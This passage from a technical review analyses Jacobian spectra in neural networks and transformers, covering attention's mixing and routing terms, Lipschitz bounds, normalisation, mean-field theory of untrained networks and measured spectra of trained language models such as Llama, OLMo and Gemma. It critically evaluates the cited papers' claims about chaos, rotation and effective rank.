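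The estimate follows the measured gain closely across the layers. Jaca and colleagues attribute the main discrepancy, in the second and third layers, to outlier tokens that inflate the average. The two assumptions hold least well in the last few layers, so the good fit there may be partly due to errors that cancel.

Jaca and colleagues call the formula a "weight-only diagnostic", but it also needs the averages of s² and d², which change with the input. This dependence makes the formula more useful for comparing inputs, because a single forward pass provides both averages with almost no extra computation. But the formula can't show which directions the layer amplifies, and two inputs that activate different neurons to the same extent would get the same estimate.

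### Attention's two responses

One attention head's output at a given token is y = Σⱼ pⱼVxⱼ, where the xⱼ are the normalised vectors of the tokens it can attend to, V combines the head's value and output weights, and the attention weights pⱼ are positive and sum to 1. They come from scores zⱼ through the softmax function, which makes pⱼ proportional to exp(zⱼ). Changing the inputs changes the output in two ways:

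δy = Σⱼ pⱼ V δxⱼ + Σⱼ δpⱼ V xⱼ

The mixing term, on the left, averages the changes using the existing attention weights. The routing term, on the right, accounts for how the attention weights change.

The routing term takes a simple form when the change affects only the token's query, the vector that the head compares with every other token to get the scores. Leaving aside position encoding, zⱼ = qᵀAxⱼ/√k, where q is the token's own normalised vector, A combines the query and key weights, and k is the width of the head. Differentiating the softmax gives δpⱼ = pⱼ(δzⱼ − δz̄), where δz̄ is the average score change under the attention weights. Substituting this into the routing term gives

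V C Aᵀ δq / √k

where C is the covariance matrix of the vectors xⱼ, weighted by pⱼ. The response is therefore large when the head attends to vectors that differ a great deal from each other. If the vectors are identical, C is zero and moving attention between them changes nothing. C is also zero if one token receives all the attention.

### Why a bound on softmax does not bound attention

The Jacobian of the softmax function is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of attention weights. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that the spectral norm of this matrix is at most 1/2, where many earlier papers had assumed a bound of 1. The norm approaches 1/2 when two tokens share nearly all the attention equally. It is 0.18 for two tokens with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.001 for a thousand tokens with equal weights.

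Evenly spread attention can still be sensitive, despite that last value. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) measures a change in the scores by its largest entry and a change in the attention weights by the sum of its absolute values. The greatest possible response is then 4P(1 − P), where P is the share of attention on a group of tokens chosen to bring P as close to one half as possible. For a thousand equally weighted tokens this is 1, the maximum. Raising half the scores slightly and lowering the other half by the same amount moves as much attention in total as it would with two tokens. The spectral norm is small because the change in scores, spread over a thousand entries, has a large Euclidean length.

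Emadi tracked this quantity through the early training of three 774-million-parameter models. The average largest attention weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174, but the median of a lower bound on the sensitivity stayed close to 1 in every sampled layer. So attention can become much more concentrated while remaining highly sensitive for most tokens.

Jaca and colleagues report that the entropy of attention in their model is between 0.4 and 0.8 of its maximum, and conclude that the routing term remains active. The entropy rules out widespread saturation on single tokens, but it doesn't determine the size of the routing term, which also depends on how much the attended vectors differ.

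The covariance C is also why attention has no global bound. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that no constant limits how much standard attention can amplify a small change if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. In the paper's one-dimensional version, each token's vector is a single number. If three tokens have values 0, t and −t, and all weights are 1, the token at 0 attends equally to all three. The derivative of its output with respect to its own value is then the variance of the three numbers plus 1/3, or 2t²/3 + 1/3. This is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. The softmax bound still holds, but as t grows, the scores change faster and the values that attention shifts between get further apart.

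Kim and colleagues proposed a variant of attention that computes scores from distances and uses the same weights for queries and keys, and proved that it has a global bound for any fixed number of tokens. For standard attention, later work has focused on local bounds. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes several for inputs within a ball, and notes that these bounds grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence.

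Inside a transformer, normalisation keeps attention's inputs within a ball, so attention's amplification has a finite bound, but that bound can be too loose to be informative. For example, Jaca and colleagues' model has 12 heads of width 128 in a stream of width 1,536. If all weight matrices have a spectral norm of 1, there are no bias terms and the normalised vectors have a root-mean-square size of 1, Emadi's formula for a bounded set of inputs gives a bound of about 3,270. The formula allows for the worst possible alignment of every matrix in every head, which a real input is very unlikely to produce.

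### Growth with the length of the text

Jaca and colleagues estimated the largest singular value of the whole-sequence attention Jacobian with 50 rounds of power iteration. It is above 1 in every layer and grows roughly as √N, where N is the number of tokens.

They attribute all the input-dependent amplification to the routing term. They argue that mixing is a weighted average, so it can't stretch a change by more than the norm of the value and output weights. Emadi proves that this is correct when a change is measured by its size at the most affected token. But power iteration measures a change's total length over all N tokens, and Emadi's limit on mixing is √N times higher for that measure.

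Attention reaches this limit when all N tokens attend only to the first one. A change to the first token's vector then appears in N outputs, so its total length grows by a factor of √N before V acts on it, even though the attention weights haven't changed. If every token instead averages evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the factor stays below 2 for texts of any length, by Hardy's inequality. Mixing alone could therefore produce the observed growth if many tokens attend to the same few positions. Measuring the two terms separately would show how much each contributes.

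### What normalisation and the skip connection do

With its learned weights γ included, the Jacobian of RMSNorm is

J_norm = (1/S) diag(γ) (I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²)

where x is now the vector in the residual stream before normalisation and S is its root-mean-square size. The input enters only through the direction of x and through S. The learned weights can stretch some coordinates more than others.

Jaca and colleagues measure the feed-forward part without the normalisation in front of it, so their results leave out the division by S, which can greatly shrink the part's response to a change. Suppose the feed-forward part has a mean-square gain of 4, so it typically doubles the length of a change, and a residual stream vector has size S = 20. With γ equal to 1, normalisation first divides the change by 20, so the feed-forward part adds a response a tenth as long as the original change. If the response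 is perpendicular to the change, the total length after the skip connection is √1.01, or about 1.005, times the original. After 56 such steps, two for each of 28 blocks, the change would be about 1.3 times its original length. Whether a real block behaves like this depends on S, and Jaca and colleagues give no values for it.

When a block's skip connection goes around the normalisation, a large S shrinks the response J_F J_norm towards zero. The Jacobian of that half of the block then approaches the identity, so changes pass through at close to their original length. To shrink a change in the residual stream, attention or the feed-forward part has to respond in a direction that opposes it. The description of normalisation as the "folding" that counteracts the stretching is therefore misleading for this kind of block.

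Older transformers instead normalise after the addition, so the normalisation also acts on the skip connection. Emadi shows that the Jacobian then has no separate identity term. Normalisation there can shrink the whole change, including the part that came through the skip connection.

Jaca and colleagues also say that the direction along x, which RMSNorm removes, expands the most. But they report no measurement showing that earlier layers amplify this component more than others, and they point out that the skip connection preserves it.

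### Does this make language models chaotic?

A spectral norm above 1 in every part is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to amplify changes. A part with a strong response can cancel much of the change that passes through the skip connection. Parts with norms well below 1 can still amplify a change when there are many of them. If 28 parts in a row each add 0.2 times the change they receive to what the skip connection carries, the change grows about 165-fold.

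Two layers that each amplify some changes can also shrink every change when applied in sequence. For example, one layer might double changes in the first coordinate and divide changes in the second by four, while the next divides changes in the first by four and doubles changes in the second. Each layer has a spectral norm of 2, but together they halve every change.

When Jaca and colleagues displaced one token's vector to test the linear approximation, the changes grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network, and shrank in the last layers. Attention and the feed-forward part both had spectral norms above 1 even in the layers where the changes stopped growing or shrank, so the separate norms did little to predict whether a change would grow. In their conclusion, they describe this as expansion through the middle of the network, which doesn't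 match the plateau they report.

The fitted power of 0.993 in the plateau shows that the response is nearly linear. It isn't evidence for or against chaos, because a network that shrinks every small change by the same factor would also give a power of 1.

The standard measure of chaos is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearby states separate per step over a very long time. For a network of fixed depth, the finite-time version is the logarithm of a singular value of the cumulative Jacobian, divided by the number of layers. A positive value means the network amplifies changes in some direction overall. That alone can't establish chaos, because chaos is a property of a process that continues indefinitely, and a forward pass ends after a few dozen layers.

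Jaca and colleagues also studied what happens to small changes over the many steps of generating text. They made tiny changes to the vectors of a prompt and let the model generate text by always choosing the most likely token. In about 90% of pairs, the changed and unchanged versions produced the same tokens for a while, during which the distance between their hidden states could shrink. Then the model chose a different token in one of them, and the two texts diverged rapidly. An exponential curve fitted the distances poorly.

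The jumps are real sensitivity, but near-ties between tokens explain them more simply than chaos does. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, even if every layer shrinks small changes. The two versions then have different texts as input, which is a large change, so their later separation is weak evidence of how the network treats small ones. Jaca and colleagues say that an initial change must exceed the rounding floor of about 0.0005, but they mostly used 0.00035 or 0.0004, so rounding may have determined much of the disturbance that reached later layers.

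Another experiment restricted how far back attention could reach. With a window of one token, the texts never diverged. They diverged almost at once with very small windows, never with medium windows, and after a delay with large ones. Medium windows prevented divergence because the altered prompt left the window before it had affected any choice of token. These results are good evidence that attention carries the disturbance forward, as expected, since no other part of a transformer passes information between tokens. They don't show that attention amplifies the disturbance exponentially.

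### Normalisation when the same layer repeats

The case for chaos is stronger in models that apply the same layer many times. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, studied attention layers that solve Sudoku puzzles by repeatedly updating their state. One of their models adds the attention output and the original input to the current state, and then applies RMSNorm to the sum. Normalisation here acts on the skip connection too. They prove that the spectral norm of one update is at most

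(max|γ| / L) (1 + η‖J_att‖)

where L is the smallest length of any token's vector before normalisation, η is the step size and J_att is the Jacobian of attention. Their RMSNorm scales vectors to length 1 before applying γ, which is why L is a length rather than a root-mean-square size.

Normalisation can also stop a rotating state from growing. Suppose an update adds to any state vector a perpendicular vector half as long. Each step rotates the state and lengthens it by a factor of √1.25, or about 1.12, which compounds to a factor of about 6 over 16 steps. Dividing by the new length removes this growth and keeps the rotation. Tomihari and Karakida prove this for rotations that all have the same speed, and observe a similar reduction in the eigenvalues of attention models.

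In these experiments, the largest Lyapunov exponent was near zero in models with normalisation, and only these models solved the puzzles with high accuracy. The successful ones had slightly positive exponents of around 0.1 per update, enough to lengthen the most amplified change about fivefold over 16 updates. The unnormalised models were too unstable for full training and had only one pass through the data, which weakens the comparison. The exponents also come from only 16 updates on a single randomly chosen puzzle. Over 10,000 updates, however, two nearly identical states moved apart exponentially, as expected in a chaotic system.

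Tomihari and Karakida's evidence on attention's two responses also differs from Jaca and colleagues' account. In a related recurrent model, Tomihari and Karakida multiplied the attention Jacobian by the current state and got a vector pointing in nearly the same direction as attention's actual output. Multiplying the mixing term alone by the state would give exactly that output, so they infer that the mixing term dominates the Jacobian. But this tests only the direction of the state, and the routing term could still be large in other directions.

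They also measured how the spectral norm of an untrained attention layer followed by normalisation changes with the number of tokens, N. It stayed roughly constant, although the best available bound on attention grows as √N. Jaca and colleagues found √N growth in trained attention without normalisation, so the two results don't conflict. Tomihari and Karakida's recurrent models have no feed-forward part, position encoding or causal mask, and their normalisation acts on the skip connection, so their exponents can't be applied to a model like Llama.

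## What do the spectra of untrained networks look like?

Most of the theory of Jacobian spectra concerns untrained networks, whose weights are still random. Researchers became interested in these spectra because of a problem with training deep networks. Training needs the gradient, which describes how the network's error changes with each layer's output. To carry the gradient from a late layer back to an early one, software multiplies it by Jᵀ, the transpose of the Jacobian J between the two layers. J and Jᵀ have the same singular values, so if J shrinks nearly every change, almost no gradient reaches the early layers and they hardly learn. If J amplifies strongly, the gradient explodes.

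Random weights also make the spectrum easier to calculate. In a very wide layer, averages over thousands of independent weights barely differ from one random draw to the next. Mean-field theory replaces the individual weights with these averages.

### The average gain of one layer

Take a plain network without attention, normalisation or skip connections. Each layer turns h into Wφ(h) + b, where φ is an activation function applied to each entry, W a weight matrix and b a vector of biases. The layer's Jacobian is W diag(φ′(h)). Suppose the weights are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ_w²/D, where D is the width. The mean-square gain is the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries divided by D:

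(1/D) Σⱼ φ′(hⱼ)² Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ²

The inner sum has D terms that average σ_w²/D, so it comes to σ_w². This leaves

χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(h)²]

where E is the average over neurons.

In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) derived the distribution of h needed to compute this average. Each entry of h is a sum of many independent terms, so it is close to Gaussian. Its variance q changes from layer to layer by the rule q → σ_w² E[φ(h)²] + σ_b², where σ_b² is the variance of the biases. With tanh activations, q settles at a fixed value, often within four layers, after which χ is the same in every layer.

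Each layer's random weights are independent of the others', so the average gains multiply and L layers have a mean-square gain of χᴸ. Over fifty layers, this is about 0.005 for χ = 0.9 and about 117 for χ = 1.1. These are squared gains, so the typical length of a change to the input falls to about 7% of its original value in the first case and grows about elevenfold in the second.

*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) derived the same factor χ per layer for gradients. The derivation relies on the false assumption that the backward pass uses weights independent of those in the forward pass, when both use the same matrices. Even so, in random networks with 240 layers of width 300, gradients grew or shrank exponentially at close to the predicted rate, over many orders of magnitude.

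### Order and chaos

The value of χ also determines whether the hidden states of two slightly different inputs converge or separate. Poole and colleagues tracked the correlation between these states through tanh networks. In the ordered phase, where χ is below 1, the states become more alike with each layer until they are perfectly correlated and the difference between the inputs is lost. In the chaotic phase, where χ is above 1, nearby states move apart until their correlation settles at some value below 1. Larger weights push a network towards chaos, and larger biases, which are the same for every input, push it towards order. Poole and colleagues call the chaotic behaviour "transient chaos" because a network has finitely many layers.

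In the ordered phase, differences between inputs fade over a characteristic number of layers, ξ = −1/log χ, which is about 9.5 when χ = 0.9. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on two sets of small images and found that the networks could learn when they had fewer than roughly 6ξ layers, or about 57 when χ = 0.9. The researchers fitted the factor of six to their results and do not explain it.

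They also tested whether the size of the gradient limits trainable depth. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, leaves the gradient's size stable near χ = 1 but makes the correlation between two inputs fade over a finite depth. Switching off only 1% of neurons limited trainable depth to about 100 layers, as expected from the fading correlations. A mean-square gain near 1 was therefore not enough for training, even in these simple networks.

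### Why an average gain of 1 is not enough

With χ = 1, the mean-square gain stays at 1 at any depth, but the singular values can still spread out. For example, suppose all layers share the same singular directions, and each layer multiplies the squared gain along each direction by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The expected squared gain is always 1, but after fifty layers the median squared gain is 0.00075, and a few directions with very large gains account for the average.

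Real layers don't share singular directions, so their spectra spread much more slowly. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated the entire distribution using free probability, a theory of products of large random matrices. For Gaussian weights and no activation function, the largest squared singular value at χ = 1 is

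(L + 1)ᴸ⁺¹ / Lᴸ

or about 2.72L for a deep network, and the variance of the squared singular values is L. The largest singular value after fifty layers is therefore about 11.7. (The paper's discussion describes the singular value itself as growing linearly, but the formula gives linear growth for its square.) A derivation from the same variance puts the participation ratio at D/(L + 1), so a network of width 4,096 has a participation ratio of about 80 after fifty layers.

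### Dynamical isometry

Dynamical isometry is the stronger condition that every singular value of the Jacobian is close to 1. A network with this property approximately preserves the length of every small input change and every gradient, along with the angles between input changes and between gradients.

Whether a network can satisfy the condition depends partly on how its weights are drawn. A square Gaussian matrix with χ = 1 has singular values spread between 0 and 2. A random orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects, so its singular values all equal 1. Products of orthogonal matrices are also orthogonal, so a network with orthogonal weights and no activation function has perfect isometry at any depth.

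This is impossible with ReLU, an activation function that sets negative numbers to zero. ReLU blocks changes at about half the neurons, and σ_w² has to be 2 to compensate. Each layer therefore amplifies some changes by √2 and destroys others. With orthogonal weights, Pennington and colleagues' formula gives a largest singular value of 11.6 after fifty layers, almost the same as for Gaussian weights without ReLU. Hard tanh, which passes small numbers unchanged and cuts off large ones, does better if few neurons reach the cutoff. If 98% stay below it, each layer can lengthen a change by a factor of at most 1/√0.98, or about 1%, which compounds to a factor of 1.66 over fifty layers. However, a network with so few neurons at the cutoff starts out almost linear.

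Pennington and colleagues tested whether isometry matters for learning by training networks with 200 layers of width 400 on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. All started at χ = 1. The most isometric networks, which used tanh and small orthogonal weights, learned several orders of magnitude faster than ReLU networks. Part of that gap may come from the activation function. Comparing orthogonal and Gaussian weights in the same tanh network avoids this problem, and in that comparison the choice of weights affected learning speed more than the choice among four training algorithms did. Isometry lasted for some time into training, but the networks that learned fastest and generalised best started slightly short of perfect isometry.

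These networks had neither skip connections nor normalisation, so the experiments don't apply directly to transformers, but researchers still use isometry as a diagnostic. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) tracks the effective rank and condition number of transformers' input-output Jacobians as they learn a series of tasks. *A new initialisation to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal Neural network* (2025) describes networks whose largest singular value stays near 1 at any depth, but which aren't fully isometric because the smaller values still spread out.

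### Skip connections and normalisation

Doshi, He and Gromov (2021) extended the theory to residual networks, which have skip connections, in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*. They introduced the averaged partial Jacobian norm, which is the mean-square gain between two chosen layers, averaged over random draws of the weights. They call a network critical if this norm stays finite or changes only as a power of depth, rather than exponentially.

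The mean-square gain of J equals that of R plus 1, plus a term proportional to the trace of R. This last term averages to zero when the weights are random, so if R has a mean-square gain of g, the block has a mean-square gain of 1 + g on average. An untrained block with a skip connection therefore never shrinks changes on average. With ReLU and no normalisation, g is the same in every block. If g = 1, fifty blocks together have a mean-square gain of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

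Normalising the input to each block's feed-forward part greatly slows this growth, because it divides R by the root-mean-square size of the residual stream. The block's gain becomes 1 + g/q, where q is the square of that size. The stream also grows, because the random outputs add up instead of cancelling. For a feed-forward part with ReLU and no biases, each block adds exactly g to q, so the gain is (q + g)/q, the new q divided by the old one. The product of these gains over all blocks is the last q divided by the first. If q starts at 1 and g = 1, the mean-square gain after fifty blocks is 51 instead of 10¹⁵. By this derivation, a random change grows on average exactly as fast as the stream.

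Doshi and colleagues prove that such networks are critical for any weight variance. The proof assumes infinite width, and in their simulations the fluctuations grew as depth approached a quarter of the width.

The shape of the spectrum also depends on where normalisation is placed. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) measured the effective rank of the input-output Jacobian in untrained stacks of feed-forward blocks without attention. It calculated effective rank from the singular values rather than their squares, which gives higher numbers. The rank levelled off at a moderate fraction of the width when normalisation came before the feed-forward part. When normalisation came after the residual addition, as in the original transformer, the rank collapsed with depth as fast as in a network without normalisation.

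The size of R relative to the identity explains the rank collapse better than the directions that normalisation removes. When normalisation comes first, the growing stream makes R smaller in later blocks, roughly as one over the square root of depth, so these blocks distort the spectrum less. This preserves the rank, but a block whose Jacobian is close to the identity also contributes little computation of its own. Normalisation after the addition resets the stream's size each time, which keeps R at full strength. This normalisation also repeatedly removes a direction from every change, including the part carried by the skip connection. Everett tested whether this causes the collapse by treating the normalisation's scale as a constant during differentiation, so that it no longer removed a direction. The rank collapsed just the same, and the removed directions accounted for at most 0.4% of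 the full rank.

Everett then trained such networks on CIFAR-10. Those whose initial effective rank had collapsed to 1–2% of the width performed close to chance. Low initial rank is a useful warning sign here, but the experiment doesn't show that it caused the failures, because Everett varied depth and weight scale, which affect much besides the rank.

### Attention, and transformers without normalisation

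In *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, Alekseev (2026) calculated averaged partial Jacobian norms for transformers. The calculation assumes that all tokens' vectors have the same length and are equally similar to each other, that their entries are Gaussian, and that every token attends equally to all tokens.

In the simplest version of the theory, attention adds nothing directly to the mean-square gain. Averaging over N tokens makes its contribution proportional to 1/N, which is negligible for a long input. Averaging preserves changes shared by all tokens, but these make up only one in N of the possible directions, so they have little effect on a mean over all directions.

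Attention does matter indirectly, because its output enlarges the residual stream and so weakens the response of later blocks. With normalisation, the mean-square gain over b blocks grows as b to the power ζ, where

ζ = (σ_F²/2) / (σ_F²/2 + σ_A²)

and σ_F² and σ_A² measure the initial weight variance in the feed-forward part and in attention's value and output matrices. The standard initial weights of the vision transformer that Alekseev used give ζ = 2/3, so doubling the depth multiplies the mean-square gain by about 1.6.

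Some recent designs replace normalisation with a function such as tanh(αh), applied separately to each entry of the residual stream. Tanh is nearly flat except around zero. As the stream grows, the share of entries close enough to zero to respond falls as 1/√q, whereas with normalisation the squared response falls as 1/q. The growth in gain therefore slows much less. For example, multiplying the factors 1 + 1/b for blocks 1 to 100 gives 101, while multiplying the factors 1 + 1/√b gives about 15 million. This growth is slower than exponential but faster than any power of depth, and Alekseev calls it subcritical.

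On real images, the theory's predictions were usually within a factor of 1.25 of the gains measured in the middle and later blocks of an untrained 128-block vision transformer. The predictions were less accurate for the early blocks, where tokens differ more from each other. In short training runs, models without normalisation learned more slowly as depth increased and failed beyond a certain depth, while normalised models learned at about the same rate at every depth tested. Each setting was run only once, so the broad trend is more reliable than the exact depth at which training failed.

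Language models fit the assumptions less well than vision transformers do. With causal attention, the first token can attend only to itself, while later tokens can also attend to those before them, so the tokens are not interchangeable. The assumption of equal attention also excludes entropy collapse, in which attention concentrates on a few tokens and training becomes unstable. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) presents a theory of untrained transformers that covers both entropy collapse and the opposite failure, in which all tokens' vectors become alike.

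### What no longer holds after training

*Deep Learning Theory Review* (2019) notes that mean-field results require very wide layers and independent, identically distributed weights. Training makes the weights dependent on one another because it adjusts them all together to reduce the same error.

Several of the steps above fail after training. The trace of R need not average to zero, so a trained block can systematically counteract the changes that reach it and shrink them. One layer's output directions can line up with the next layer's most amplified input directions, or point away from them, so multiplying the average gains of single layers no longer gives their combined gain. Entries of the residual stream need not be Gaussian, and attention is usually far from uniform. Fernando and Guitchounts find that training reshapes the Jacobians of language models. Some of the theory may still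 hold, since Everett reports validating the assumptions behind one of the paper's scaling arguments in the language models GPT-2 Small and Medium both before and after training.

With random weights, the spectrum also depends little on the input. In the plain, infinitely wide network, the input affects the spectrum only through q, and with tanh even that dependence disappears after a few layers. Two inputs activate different neurons, which gives their Jacobians different singular directions, but the singular values are the same. In the transformer theory, the spectrum also depends on how similar the tokens are, but not on what they mean. If two tasks produce different spectra in a trained model, the difference must therefore come from what the model learned, unless it is due to finite width or to simple properties such as the size and similarity of the token vectors.

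## What do the spectra of trained language models look like?

Fernando and Guitchounts computed exact block Jacobians in three trained models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. Llama and OLMo have 32 blocks and a residual stream of width 4,096, while Gemma has 42 blocks and a width of 2,560. For OLMo, they also used a checkpoint from before training and one from a third of the way through. The untrained checkpoint differs from the final model only in its weights, so comparing the two shows what training changes.

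At every block, they took the last token's vector from each of 1,000 passages of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and computed one Jacobian per passage. They calculated condition numbers from these individual Jacobians, but eigenvalues and singular directions from each block's mean Jacobian, which may not resemble the Jacobian at any actual input.

### Singular values by depth

In Llama, the median condition number is about a million in the first five blocks. It falls to between 100 and 1,000 in the next fifteen and climbs back to between 100,000 and a million in the last twelve. OLMo and Gemma show a similar U-shape. (Later passages of the paper give a range of 84 to about 100,000, without naming the model.)

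For comparison, a square matrix of independent Gaussian entries with Llama's width typically has a condition number of about 20,000. The middle blocks therefore stretch changes more evenly than a random matrix would, which is unsurprising given the skip connection, and the outer blocks stretch them less evenly.

The U-shape comes mainly from the smallest singular value, which drops sharply at both ends of the network, while the largest stays fairly stable from the middle blocks onwards. So the condition number here mostly reflects how much a block shrinks a single direction out of 4,096, the one it shrinks most. Condition numbers near a million are close to the limit of 32-bit precision, so their exact size means little.

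*Analyzing Spectral Information of Transformers* (Vo and Tong, 2025), a preliminary workshop paper, measured the other end of the spectrum, the largest singular values. It computed separate Jacobians for the attention and feed-forward parts of GPT-2, an older model with 12 layers, on sentences from Shakespeare. The spectral norms are high in the first and last layers and typically 15 to 45 in the layers between them. These Jacobians include the normalisation but not the skip connection, which adds the identity and so can change a spectral norm by at most 1. Each half of a block in GPT-2 can therefore lengthen some small change by a factor of at least 14 or so.

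They also report that the ratio σ₂/σ₁ is higher in attention than in the feed-forward part, and conclude that attention concentrates its response in fewer directions. By their definition, a higher ratio implies the opposite, because the ratio is 1 when the two leading singular values are equal and close to 0 when one dominates.

It isn't clear how far a depth profile measured in one model generalises to others. Aubry and colleagues examined more than 30 language models and found no consistent trend with depth in the largest singular values of the residual Jacobian. The distribution of singular values also differed considerably between models.

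### Rotation, shear and the skip connection

Fernando and Guitchounts' main claim is about directions, which they compare using self-alignment, the overlap between a block's 64 leading input directions and its 64 leading output directions. Self-alignment is 1 if the two sets span the same space, and 64 divided by the width if they are unrelated. The table gives averages over the early, middle and late blocks.

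| Model | Early | Middle | Late | Unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untrained | 0.635 | 0.951 | 0.979 | 0.016 |
| OLMo, trained | 0.428 | 0.653 | 0.859 | 0.016 |
| Llama | 0.073 | 0.299 | 0.556 | 0.016 |
| Gemma | 0.005 | 0.061 | 0.660 | 0.025 |

They describe these numbers as a gradient from "rotation-dominated" early layers to nearly symmetric late ones. The table also shows that training lowers self-alignment in OLMo at every depth, but least in the late blocks.

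J becomes more symmetric with depth, mostly because of the skip connection. The skip connection adds the identity matrix to R, and the identity is symmetric, so J is close to symmetric when R is small by comparison. In Llama, the size of R relative to J (each measured as the square root of the sum of squared entries) falls from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth. The self-alignment of R alone stays below about 0.20 everywhere. Fernando and Guitchounts also conclude from these two measurements that the trend in J mostly reflects the skip connection.

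The Henrici departure from normality allows a sharper test. Any square matrix can be written in Schur form as

J = Q(Λ + N)Q*

where Q is unitary (the complex counterpart of a rotation or reflection), Q* is its inverse, Λ is diagonal and holds the eigenvalues, and N has nonzero entries only above the diagonal. A normal matrix has N = 0, and the Henrici departure is the size of N divided by the size of J. In Llama it falls from 0.91 to 0.47.

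Subtracting the identity from J to get R lowers every eigenvalue by 1 and leaves N unchanged, so R's departure from normality is J's departure divided by the relative size of R. If the published extremes come from the same blocks, R's departure is 0.94 early in the network and 0.91 late. By this derivation, the block's own contribution, R, is almost equally non-normal at every depth, and only its share of J shrinks.

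A growing residual stream could explain why the share of R shrinks. Aubry and colleagues found that token vectors grow roughly exponentially with depth in most trained models. Llama normalises the input to each half of a block, which divides R by the size of the stream. Comparing the share of R with the size of the stream in each block would test this. Averaging the Jacobians may also reduce the share, since it cancels parts of R that differ between inputs but does not change the identity.

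Llama's early blocks behave more like a shear than a rotation. A shear responds strongly to changes in one direction by moving the vector in another. "Rotation" is the wrong name for what these blocks do, because a rotation has a condition number of 1 and a Henrici departure of 0, while they have a condition number of about a million and a departure of about 0.91. They are further from normal than a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, which has a departure of about 0.71 because the squared magnitudes of its eigenvalues add up to only half as much as its squared singular values.

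Gemma's early blocks have an average self-alignment of 0.005, and one block's is as low as 0.0003. Unrelated directions would give 0.025, with little variation. So the input directions to which these blocks respond most strongly overlap with the output directions of those responses much less than they would by chance.

Fernando and Guitchounts' other evidence for rotation is that about 98% of the eigenvalues are complex. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs, and each pair describes a plane in which the matrix rotates vectors as well as rescaling them. But almost any large matrix has mostly complex eigenvalues. An n × n Gaussian matrix has about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues on average, which is a standard result in random matrix theory. For n = 4,096 that is 51, which leaves 98.8% complex. For Gemma's width the figure is 98.4%. Adding the identity doesn't turn a complex eigenvalue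 into a real one, so the skip connection doesn't change the count.

The count also includes any eigenvalue with an imaginary part above one millionth, however small the rotation. The late blocks can therefore be nearly symmetric and still have 98% complex eigenvalues, although an exactly symmetric matrix has none. Evidence for learned rotation would have to come from comparing the angles of the eigenvalues with those of random matrices that have the same share of R.

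Training also affects which coordinates of the residual stream a block amplifies. Fernando and Guitchounts linked each coordinate to the 20 others with which it correlates most strongly across passages, and used an algorithm to divide this network into communities. Blocks in trained OLMo tend to respond more strongly to a change in a coordinate with links to several communities. This effect is statistically significant in none of the 32 blocks before training, 14 at the intermediate checkpoint and 24 at the end. In Gemma, 4 blocks show it and 13 show the reverse. The typical effect is modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation in the final OLMo model. The number of blocks that show the effect also depends heavily on the algorithm. With three alternatives, it appears in only 4 to 12 blocks of trained OLMo, compared with 24 for the preferred algorithm.

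### What a one-token context leaves out

All these Jacobians come from an isolated block that receives a single token, so the attention weights can't change and the routing term is exactly zero. Attention then just multiplies the normalised vector by a matrix that is the same for every passage.

In real text, the last token usually spreads its attention over many earlier tokens. If a head gives the token itself a weight of 0.1, the mixing term in the head's response to a change in that token is a tenth of its value in the isolated block. The isolated block therefore overstates this term, and it omits another part of attention's response.

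The missing context also changes the input to the feed-forward part, because attention in the isolated block can add only what it computes from the token itself, nothing from the rest of the passage. The feed-forward Jacobian is therefore evaluated at a vector that the model would not produce on that passage.

How much this changes the spectra is unknown. The feed-forward weights are the same in either setting, and broad trends with depth may well hold in both. But the published values were measured under an artificial condition, and they can't show how attention's sensitivity varies between passages. One could instead keep the context and differentiate the last token's output with respect to its own input, which would give a matrix of the same size and require the same number of Jacobian products.

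### From one block to the whole network

Fernando and Guitchounts then multiplied the Jacobians of successive blocks and measured the effective rank of the product. In Llama, it falls from about 436 for the last block alone to 6.7 for all 32 blocks. In Gemma, the effective rank for all blocks is 5.9. In OLMo, it is about 326 before training and about 42 after.

Multiplying the token-to-itself Jacobians is valid in principle for the last token. With causal attention, a change to its vector can't affect any other token, so the product is the complete cumulative Jacobian. However, the matrices multiplied here come from isolated blocks, so their product still leaves out the context.

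Some of the starting values are too low because the computation kept only the 512 largest singular values for Llama's spectra and OLMo's cumulative products, which limits their effective rank to at most 512. Llama's value of 436 is close to this limit, so the true effective rank of its last block may be much higher. The complete spectrum of untrained OLMo's last block has an effective rank of 4,006.

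OLMo's end-to-end value falls about eightfold between initialisation and the end of training, from 326 to 42, although the ceiling may have lowered the 326. The paper describes the trained value as two orders of magnitude below initialisation, but that compares the whole trained network's 42 with 4,006 for a single untrained block.

Truncation affects the low end-to-end values less. Gemma's 5.9 comes from a complete decomposition, and a separate calculation that keeps 512 values gives 5.92. For OLMo, two truncated calculations that multiply the blocks in opposite orders give 42 and 55.5, so the OLMo figure is accurate to within perhaps a third.

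One block with a few dominant singular values is enough to give the whole product a low effective rank, even if every other block is the identity, so a low effective rank doesn't imply that the network narrows the response gradually. In Llama, the effective rank falls most steeply when the product is extended to include the earliest blocks. The participation ratio of single blocks ranges from 9 to 1,860, so some blocks have very few dominant directions on their own.

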